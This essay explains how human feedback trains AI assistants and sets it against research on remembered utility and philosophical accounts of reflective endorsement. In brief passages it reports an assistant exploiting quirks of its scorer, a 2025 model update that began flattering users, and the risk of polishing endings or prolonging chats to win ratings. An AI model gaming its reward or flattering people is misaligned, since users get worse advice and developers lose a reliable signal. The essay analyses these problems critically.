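# Momentary, remembered and reflectively endorsed judgments in human feedback for AI

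## How human feedback on AI answers is collected

Human feedback means people's judgments of an AI system's answers, which developers use to train the system further. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. After this stage, a model is as likely to continue the text of a question as to answer it. Developers therefore train it again, partly on the choices of people who are shown two answers and asked to pick the better one. The best-known method for training on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer.

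A rater is anyone who judges an AI answer for training or evaluation. The user is the person who asked the AI for help and is affected by the results. Sometimes they are the same person, but often the rater is a paid stranger. People give most ratings within seconds or minutes of reading the answer, and it isn't obvious whether such quick judgments reflect how the exchange feels, how the person will remember it, or what they would approve of after thinking it over.

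### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to quit a job. Answer A warmly encourages quitting, saying that the user's unhappiness is worth trusting and that someone with so much energy will be fine. Answer B is cooler in tone. It sets out how many months of expenses the user's savings would have to cover, lists alternatives such as a transfer or looking for a new job while still employed, and ends with questions to settle first, including health insurance and the notice period.

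*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model on those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected people's preferences. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, and the project gathered roughly 118,000 of them for helpfulness. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and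 nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking also yields two-way comparisons, 36 of them when there are nine answers.

Developers then fit a preference model to the pile. This is a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number instead of text. (Many papers call it a reward model.) The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the preference model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B for the same prompt x, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

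$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the encouraging answer scores 1.5 and the cautious one 0.4. The gap is 1.1 and e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%, of raters will pick the encouraging answer. The prediction would be 50% if the scores were equal and 25% if they were swapped.

Fitting the model reverses this calculation, going from recorded choices to scores. For each choice, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In this example, the loss is 0.29 if the rater picks A. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.39, and the program moves the two scores closer together. If many raters judged this pair and split three to one, the gap between the scores would settle near 1.1. But a pair seldom gets many judgments. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues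 had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. A preference model therefore has to learn from thousands of different pairs which features of an answer are associated with being picked.

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding ten to both would change nothing, so a score helps predict which reply a rater will choose but doesn't measure how much the reply benefits anyone. Strength of preference is also mostly ignored. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, then discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A rater who found A slightly nicer would count as much as one who thought B might save the user from ruin. The formula has no term for helpfulness either, and it worked just as well in a second exercise, where Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behavior and pick the *more harmful*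 reply.

In the last step, the assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness choices were very well calibrated on answers like those in the data. When a model gave an answer a 75% chance of being picked, people picked it about three times in four. They also split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. The two models' scores showed similar progress by the assistant up to around 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the assistant gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was exploiting quirks of its scorer. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting a penalty from the score when the assistant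 moved too far from the starting model. In their set-up, a training episode ended as soon as the answer was scored, so the score could not reflect whether a user went on to quit or how that turned out.

### Paid raters and users

Both projects used contract workers. OpenAI hired about 40, chosen partly by a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Two workers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. Anthropic checked how well workers wrote rather than how they labelled, and let them apply their own sense of "helpful". Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Most of Anthropic's data came from workers paid by the task, which, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, rewarded quick conversations. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference data are judgments made under instructions,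 cultural context and time pressure, and are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are.

Ordinary users give feedback without guidelines, by pressing a thumb or a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's AI chatbot as a training signal. About one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the probability that an answer would get one. Each answer is labeled on its own, and one without a heart counts as a zero, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react. They then combined this model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons.

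OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model. An April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people.

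Developers who have both kinds of feedback tend to trust the paid kind more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices of trained annotators. Predictions of users' reactions played a supporting part because the raw signals were noisy. For example, users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the final concrete answer, so a model trained on thumbs came to favor long replies over questions. In the job example, a user might likewise find every question at the end of answer B useful and still not give B a thumbs-up.

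### When, with what knowledge, and from whose standpoint

Anyone who designs a rating request determines, deliberately or by default, when raters are asked, what they know by then, and whose standpoint they take. The instructions published in 2022 show all three choices.

The timing of feedback varies less than other aspects of how it is collected. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose an answer at every turn, before the conversation could continue. OpenAI's contractors chose after reading a batch of answers on a screen. Both groups gave immediate ratings, which are judgments made during an exchange or right after it, before anyone has used the answer. Users' reactions are also immediate, though Han and colleagues noticed that people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues observe in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that most preference datasets capture short-term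 preferences.

The timing of feedback limits what a rater can know. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often give feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or met any consequences. Paid raters usually know even less. OpenAI's contractors had to infer what a stranger wanted from the prompt alone, and could not see where the answer would end up. For a while they also marked answers as "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A contractor comparing A and B would not know how long the user's savings would last, while the user would know that but not how long the next job search would take.

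Raters may make little use even of facts they could look up. Anthropic's instructions asked crowdworkers to fact-check specific claims and warned them not to reward falsehoods, but Bai and colleagues did not expect much checking in practice. They report that workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

The two companies' instructions differ most in the standpoint contractors are asked to take. OpenAI published an excerpt from the labelling guide for its final evaluations, in which the guiding principle for borderline cases was "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant trying to help with the task. Contractors applying this principle take the user's place and judge by their own taste. Elsewhere in the same guide, they consider the user from the outside. If two answers are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, they rank the one more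 likely to harm the end user lower. Contractors also put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same contractor could in good faith reverse their ranking of a pair of answers between the two stages.

At Anthropic, crowdworkers rated replies to messages they had written themselves, so the rater and the user were nominally the same person. Anthropic told workers to consider whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest attempt to "directly help me", or to draw out information that would make it easier to help later, and to expect the kind of help a friend or subject expert would give. This brings the rater closer to the user than OpenAI's arrangement did, although a worker who types "should I quit my job?" as a paid task may not be deciding whether to quit.

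The instructions also allow workers to prefer either answer in the job example. They say that helping with a difficult personal situation might mean showing empathy, but that on a practical matter the assistant should be concise and not prolong things with irrelevant questions. Quitting a job is both, so one careful worker could reward A for its warmth, another could reward B for its substance, and a third could mark B down for the questions at the end.

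These documents are now historical. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI graders using written specifications, constitutions or rubrics produce some of the feedback that people once gave. Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback still plays a central role.

### Questions one could ask about the two answers

The question "which answer is better?" can be any of several related requests, depending on the three choices. Each request below is reasonable to make about A and B.

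| Question | When | What the judge knows | Standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer do you like more? | Right after reading | Both texts and the user's own circumstances | The user, as they feel now |
| Which makes you want to keep talking? | During the conversation | The exchange so far | The user, or a rater playing the user |
| Which would you rather have received, had you asked this? | Right after reading | The prompt and both texts | A paid rater in the user's place |
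| Which is closer to what a knowledgeable friend would say? | Right after reading | Both texts and general knowledge of jobs and money | Someone who wishes the user well |
| Which is likelier to leave the user better off in a year? | After a pause to think | Both texts and the rater's own forecast | The user's future |
| Which do you prefer after reading how each course might turn out? | After a simulation | Both texts and invented outcomes | The user or a rater |
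| Looking back, how good was that conversation? | Weeks later | A memory of the exchange | The user in retrospect |
| Now that you have quit or stayed, how do you rate the answer you got? | Months later | What in fact happened | The user after the event |
| Which would the user approve with the relevant facts and time to reflect? | At any point | More than the user knew when asking | The user's own values, better informed |

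Several of these resemble existing practice. Nie and colleagues had annotators rank replies by how engaging they were, which is roughly the second. The third is close to OpenAI's guiding principle, and the fourth is close to Anthropic's instructions.

One user could answer the questions in the column differently without contradiction, for example by liking A on Monday evening and being glad of B by the spring. But a preference model gives each answer a single score. If a developer pools choices collected under several of these questions, the score mixes them in a way that depends on how many choices came from each question. Han and colleagues avoided this by training separate models, but then had to decide how much weight to give each. They used 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0.1 or 0.3 for the heart.

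## Experienced and remembered utility

People can judge a conversation during it or afterwards, and the two judgments can differ. Much of what psychologists know about the difference comes from studies of pain in the 1990s. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) built a theory around those studies. The title refers to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain. Economists now mostly use it for the weight people give to an outcome, as shown by their choices.

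Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. Experienced utility, which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call "total utility", is the total instant utility over an episode such as a holiday, an operation or a conversation. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the whole episode to have been. Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a choice, which an observer infers from what the person picks.

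The 1997 paper illustrates how decision utility and experienced utility can differ by describing a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives a painful shock. Every morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility, and someone who watched only the patient's choices could not tell which toaster was faulty.

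### When moments can be added up

Suppose someone records how they feel throughout an episode that lasts from time 0 to time T. This gives a curve u(t), which is above zero when the moment is pleasant and below zero when it is unpleasant. Experienced utility is the area between the curve and the zero line, with the parts below the line counting as negative:

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

For a conversation, this means multiplying each turn's score by its duration and adding up the results. If all turns are equally long, adding up the scores alone gives the same ranking of conversations.

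Adding isn't obviously the right way to combine moments, so Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin asked what someone would have to accept about comparing episodes for adding to be correct. In the table, f, g and h are records of feelings, fg means f followed by g, f ≽ g means f is at least as good as g overall, and f ~ g means they are equally good.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral time | Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad changes nothing | If n is neutral throughout, fn ~ f |
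| Monotonicity | Making a moment feel better never makes the episode worse | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g |
| Separability | If one stretch is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after | If f ≽ g, then fh ≽ gh and hf ≽ hg |
| Time neutrality | A given feeling counts the same whenever it occurs | fg ~ gf |
| Equal steps | Raising two records by the same amount for the same length of time leaves their ranking unchanged | If f ≽ g, then f + c ≽ g + c |

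Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin proved that anyone who accepts neutral time, monotonicity and separability must rank episodes by the area under the curve, possibly after rescaling the curve so that a pain of 8 counts as more than twice a pain of 4. The order of moments then doesn't affect the ranking, a property called time neutrality, because an area doesn't depend on the order of its parts. Someone who accepts equal steps along with neutral time and monotonicity can use the scores without rescaling them. These results require a scale with a fixed zero, which Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think people have. They compare it to water that feels neither hot nor cold.

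Separability would be a strange assumption about activities because, as they point out, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or at a computer. They apply the condition to feelings instead. If the walk is less enjoyable after tennis, the afternoon's scores will already be lower, so no further correction is needed.

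They argue for time neutrality on the grounds that experienced utility, unlike a decision, is not viewed from any particular date. They add that giving less weight to later moments creates a bias toward actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive ones.

### What people remember

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand spent 60 seconds in water at 14°C. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14°C and then another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water by about one degree, which hurt most students less but was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. All the students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

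Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. During the trials, they had turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. Five of the other 11 did. Turning the dial might have drawn attention to the ending, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but these judgments had little to do with their choices. The researchers doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water.

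The result fits the peak-end rule, according to which people's memory of an episode follows the average of its most intense moment and its last one:

$$R = \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

It also illustrates duration neglect, meaning that the length of an episode has little or no effect of its own on how people remember it. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman had found both patterns with short films, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation), which ran for 45 seconds or about two minutes. The peak-end average had a correlation of 0.77 with remembered pleasure and 0.69 with remembered displeasure. After controlling for that average, the correlations between length and memory were 0.06 and −0.02.

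In 1996 Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients. They studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. Pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes predicted how much pain patients remembered. The colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every minute, and the peak-end average had a correlation of 0.67 with their later rating of the procedure. Duration had a correlation of 0.03 with that rating, even though the examinations varied widely around an average of 23 minutes.

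Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a less painful ending would improve patients' memory of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to the usual procedure or to an extended one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain near the end averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the usual group, and patients later rated the whole experience at 4.4 and 4.9 respectively. Over about five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the usual group returned for another colonoscopy. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' histories, the reasons for the examination and what the doctors had found.

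This trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves patients' memory of a procedure, but it doesn't replicate the cold-water result that people prefer more pain. The extended procedure took less than a minute longer on average, and its average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 "pain-minutes" for the extended group and 99 for the other, so the patients who remembered the procedure more favorably had probably not suffered more in total. Average pain (correlation 0.56) also predicted memory better than peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final minutes (0.33) did separately.

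A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, had similar results. It pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end score and people's later evaluations, so the peak and the end account for about a third of the variation in those evaluations. The average of all the moments predicted them about as well, while duration had essentially no effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for duration neglect than for the idea that only peaks and endings matter. The average and the peak-end score probably rise and fall together in most episodes and diverge only in unusual ones, like the slowly warming water.

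### Two ten-turn conversations

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for help getting a deposit back. The tenant scores every turn from −5 to 5, with 0 as neither good nor bad, and all turns take equally long. In a smooth conversation, the assistant is quick and pleasant throughout. In a bumpy one, it misunderstands the lease and asks tedious questions about dates and receipts, but at turn nine it writes a letter that the tenant loves.

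| Conversation | Scores for turns 1 to 10 | Sum | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 29 | 2.9 | (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 |
| Bumpy | 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 5, 4 | 14 | 1.4 | (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5 |

The smooth conversation has about twice the experienced utility of the bumpy one. But if the tenant's memory follows the peak-end rule, the bumpy conversation will seem much better a few days later.

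If the smooth conversation runs on for five more turns of mildly pleasant chat, each scoring 1, the sum rises from 29 to 34, the average falls to about 2.3 and the peak-end score falls to 2. A developer who trained an assistant to maximize the sum would reward it for prolonging every pleasant conversation. The theory's answer is to count what the tenant would otherwise have done with the time. Five turns at 1 are a loss if dinner with friends would have scored 3, but a developer can't learn about that alternative from the chat log.

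The peak-end score is ambiguous when an episode mixes good and bad moments. If turn four of the bumpy conversation had scored −5, there would be two equally intense peaks, and the rule doesn't specify which to use. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin acknowledged that none of their experiments mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Ganzach and Yaor (2019) studied mixed experiences in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect*. Starting from the idea that people remember negative information better, they predicted that the ending would matter more, and the peak less, for remembered good feelings than for remembered bad ones. On this view, one infuriating reply could determine how frustrating the tenant remembers the conversation being, even if the letter at the end still makes it seem pleasant.

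### What each kind of feedback records

A reaction to a single reply, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, is the closest chat products come to measuring instant utility, but it is only a rough measure. Most messages get no reaction, and a user may give a thumbs-up because the reply was correct, regardless of how it felt to read.

A choice between two replies at each turn records decision utility but doesn't set a zero point. Only the differences between a preference model's scores matter, so adding the scores up over a conversation makes no sense. Adding 1 to every score would change no prediction, but it would raise the total for a fifteen-turn conversation by five points more than the total for a ten-turn one.

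When a user leaves a conversation and gives the whole of it a thumbs-up, that rating is a form of remembered utility, even though the conversation ended only seconds earlier. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, draw on older psychology to explain that people combining several impressions tend to give extra weight to the first and the last, and that the last counts most when they judge without delay. In many products the thumbs-up button sits under a single message, which makes it hard to know whether the user is rating that message or the whole conversation that led to it.

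A survey next week also records remembered utility, with more time for details to fade. The ending may have less influence by then, but probably still some. In the early colonoscopy research, the worst and final moments still predicted patients' judgments a month later. The wording of the survey matters too. In a study of everyday well-being, Mitja Back and co-authors (2025) found that the effects of peaks and endings depended on whether the question was global or more specific. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggested asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then multiplying the two to account for duration, which people otherwise neglect. The landlord may also have replied by next week, and knowing the result distorts judgments in other ways, such as outcome bias.

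Researchers who study search engines and dialogue systems have compared ratings of single turns with ratings of whole sessions, and have mostly found that endings count for more. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems (2022)* reports that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did. In that study, 96% of relevant replies belonged to satisfactory dialogues, but so did 43% of irrelevant ones, so a bad turn often did little harm to the overall rating. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation (2024)* reports that user studies of web search have also found that recent results weigh more heavily, and that measures that account for this have tracked satisfaction best.

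Engineers use both kinds of information. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation (2019)*, ten people pursued 40 goals with Amazon's Alexa and gave 1,042 ratings of whole dialogues. The model built to predict these ratings used details of the last turn, statistics over all turns, and the average estimated satisfaction per turn. These inputs roughly combine the "end" with the average and leave out the peak.

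Even studies with turn-by-turn scores don't always capture how the turns felt at the time. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 users brought their own questions to 25 people who played the part of an AI system by searching the web and replying. After the conversation was over, users rated each turn and then the whole conversation, so a user rating turn three already knew whether turn nine had solved the problem. Outsiders also rated the same conversations, and their ratings showed some agreement with the users' but also considerable differences.

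Which level is better depends on what a developer wants to find out. Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers compare chatbots turn by turn and over whole conversations. Turn-by-turn comparison worked well when one bot plainly fitted the context better. Whole-conversation comparison worked best when the difference appeared only after several turns, as it might with a bot that repeats itself. However, *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark (2026)* argues that whole-conversation scores can dilute the few turns that decided whether the user was satisfied. In the bumpy conversation, the developer would learn nothing about turn four from a single thumbs-up.

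### Objections to adding up moments

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that feelings are separable, because the order of experiences seems to matter a great deal. Suppose John plays football and then has a beer. His enjoyment is 6 for the game and 7 for the beer, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, his enjoyment is only 5 for the beer and −3 for the game, which he now plays on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

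Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin address much of this by distinguishing activities from feelings. Swapping the order of the football and the beer changes how each one feels, and the two totals correctly reflect that change. Mitrouchev is not fully satisfied and suggests that separability holds only for episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other. Comparing two complete conversations does not seem to require such a gap, since the scores already reflect how the turns affected each other.

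It is harder for a developer to decide which reply to reward. The tedious questions in the bumpy conversation scored 0 and −1, but the letter at turn nine may have depended on them. Rewarding each turn by its own score would teach the assistant to skip the questions.

Mitrouchev also questions time neutrality. Someone might care less about an unpleasant hour at work than about an hour at home with the cat, and so give the hour at work less weight. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that such weights need a reason. He imagined a person who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. The day of the week is no reason to prefer the agony, and Parfit held that a pain being more than a year away is likewise no reason to care less about it.

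Another objection is that memories have value of their own. Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden wrote in 2005 that people may see life as a stock of good and bad memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie. By 2018 Kahneman had come to believe that people care more about being satisfied with their lives than about feeling happy from moment to moment. If so, the students who chose the long trial may not have made a mistake.

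One reply is that enjoying a memory is an experience too, so the moments spent enjoying it belong in the sum. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin count the slide shows after a safari as part of the outcome. This is fair, but as Mitrouchev notes, counting such moments makes experienced utility much harder to measure. It also doesn't justify the cold-water choice, since the students gave no sign of accepting extra pain for a nicer memory.

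The 1993 researchers saw a dilemma for doctors. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet most people who had been through both procedures would probably choose the longer one again. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. The temptation to improve the memory is easier to give in to with an assistant, because a warm closing paragraph takes the user only a few seconds to read and may improve their memory of the whole conversation without changing any of the advice.

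Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin acknowledge that feeling is not all that matters, and limit their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard. That judgment is easy to make about the pain of a colonoscopy, but harder to make about the tenant, who came to the assistant for money and would presumably put up with a dull hour to get it.

### Why neither measure shows whether the advice was good

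Suppose the letter in the bumpy conversation cites a law that doesn't apply where the tenant lives. The tenant doesn't know this, so turn nine still scores 5 and turn ten still scores 4, which leaves the sum at 14 and the peak-end score at 4.5. Both formulas use only the tenant's feelings during the conversation, so a mistake the tenant doesn't notice can't change either result.

Extending the record would help a little. If the tenant kept scoring each day for two months, the landlord's refusal would lower the total. But the total would also depend on whether the landlord was willing to pay, so it could fall after an excellent letter or rise after a useless one. It would also miss some mistakes entirely. If the law entitled the tenant to twice the deposit and the assistant failed to mention this, the tenant could get the deposit back, feel pleased for years and never learn of the omission.

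## What it means to endorse an answer on reflection

A person reflectively endorses an answer if they would approve of it, by their own values, after getting adequate information and thinking carefully. The tenant whose letter cited the wrong law liked the letter at the time and would probably remember it favorably. But the tenant would not have endorsed it on reflection, because learning a single fact about the law would have changed their mind.

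The word "would" means that an answer can qualify even if nobody has reflected on it, so a developer can only estimate endorsement from the ratings people actually give. Several kinds of rating are easy to mistake for endorsement. For example, the user who asked whether to quit a job received a warm answer A and a cautious answer B. On Monday evening, after a row with the manager, the user prefers A. By Wednesday the user has calmed down and prefers B, but still doesn't know how long the next job search would take.

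Sometimes a person, unlike the user with the job, already has the facts and lacks only calm. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his hand, which is stuck under a boulder. He really doesn't want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could think dispassionately.

Six months later the user knows much more, but only about the course they took, and luck can make poor advice look good. A careers adviser may know more than the user at any point, but might prefer B only because they care more about security than the user does. An expert can supply missing information, but whether the user would endorse the answer depends on the user's own values.

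### Wanting to want something

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of how people can endorse some of their desires and not others. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt called it a second-order volition if the person also wants that first-order desire to move them to act. A doctor who wants to feel a craving for drugs in order to understand addicted patients, but does not want to act on it, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

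Frankfurt compared three people with the same addiction. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes not to act on that desire, while a willing addict is delighted to have the desire. A "wanton" addict has no view about which desires to act on. All three take the drug, so someone who saw only their choices could not tell them apart. A developer has the same problem with a user who talks to a companion chatbot until two every morning. Long sessions and heart reactions don't show whether the user is content to spend the nights this way or wishes the urge would go away.

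Second-order volitions are not a complete standard for good advice. Lecture notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College raise the question of why one should stop at the second order when people could also have third- or fourth-order volitions. They also raise the question of whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with each other, for example through upbringing. Someone raised to feel ashamed of wanting a musical career might be freer following the first-order desire than the second-order one. Second-order volitions can also rest on factual mistakes. The user with the job may wholeheartedly want to be someone who takes risks and still be wrong about how long their savings will last.

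### A better-informed self

Another philosopher, Peter Railton, directly addresses ignorance in his analysis of what it means for something to be good for a person. The analysis appears in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), which reprints his 1986 essay "Moral Realism". His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so on Railton's account drinking them is good for him.

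The account can be set out as six premises about a person A:

1. A may want things that are not good for A, through ignorance, confusion or lack of thought.
2. The remedy is to imagine A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of A's own makeup and circumstances, unlimited imagination and no errors in choosing means to ends.
3. The thing to ask A+ is what A+ would want A to want, supposing A+ were to find themselves in A's actual position.
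4. Facts about A's constitution and circumstances determine the answer, whatever A believes about it.
5. Something is good for A if and only if it satisfies an interest of the kind A+ identifies in this way.
6. If A became convinced that A+ would not support one of A's desires, A would feel this as a reason against acting on it.

These are called ideal-advisor theories because A+ gives advice rather than simply choosing for themselves. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post by crazy88 and a co-author, explains why this matters. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up the showtimes. A fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no desire to look them up, but would still advise the ordinary person to do so.

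### Why correct people's desires at all?

Few people would deny that what someone wants can differ from what is good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after tasting it.

It is harder to explain why correcting the wants should be the remedy. The philosopher David Enoch compared correcting them to replacing a watch's batteries, which people do because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, replacing the batteries would be pointless. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for them, Enoch saw no reason to improve the desires first. And if improving their desires helps people find out what is good for them, then their desires don't make it good.

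Sobel replies that a desire for an option should be a response to what the option is really like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have them cleanse their palate between flavors. The tester wants each preference to be a response to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste, which doesn't assume there is a correct flavor. This seems a good reply, but a developer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because on either view a judgment by someone who understands the options is better evidence than one by someone who doesn't.

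### Can one person compare all the lives open to them?

Sobel had earlier been much less sympathetic to ideal advisors. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he calls it "unworkable" to define well-being by the preferences people would have with full information. crazy88's post sets out four of his objections. One is that people's outlooks change with age, so someone has a different fully informed self at 30 and at 60. The two may give conflicting advice, and any choice between them looks arbitrary.

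Two more objections concern experience. Sobel holds that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. The advisor would therefore have to live each possible life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a quiet religious life after fifty others may be very unlike living it, and the procedure might drive the advisor insane. The second objection is that an advisor used to such a rich existence might see the ordinary person's life the way people would see their own lives after severe brain damage, and decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

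Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Rosati considered someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life requires the person to develop some sensibilities and lose others, so comparing them is different from comparing two flavors of ice cream. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that no independent personality remained to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

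One commenter on the blog post doubts that having lived a life makes someone the best judge of it. If the commenter were addicted to heroin, they would think heroin an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give them heroin now. Another commenter responds to the "better off dead" objection that an advisor with a much better life would presumably recommend improving the ordinary person's life, not ending it.

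The post suggests handling conflicts between ages with a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several informed versions of the person, from different times and with different histories, would vote and trade with one another. But a third commenter asks why voting should work between versions of one person if it doesn't settle how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. With a parliament, no single advisor has to live every life, but someone still has to choose the members and their voting power.

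### Would the person care what the advisor wants?

Rosati also argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about. The advisor needs empathy to understand how much a person's blunt criticism hurts their friends. If the person lacks empathy, they may be no more moved by the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of a chocolate-obsessed version of themselves. One reply is that people also have ideals about who they want to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, treats these ideals as part of a person's motivation, which gives the advisor more to appeal to.

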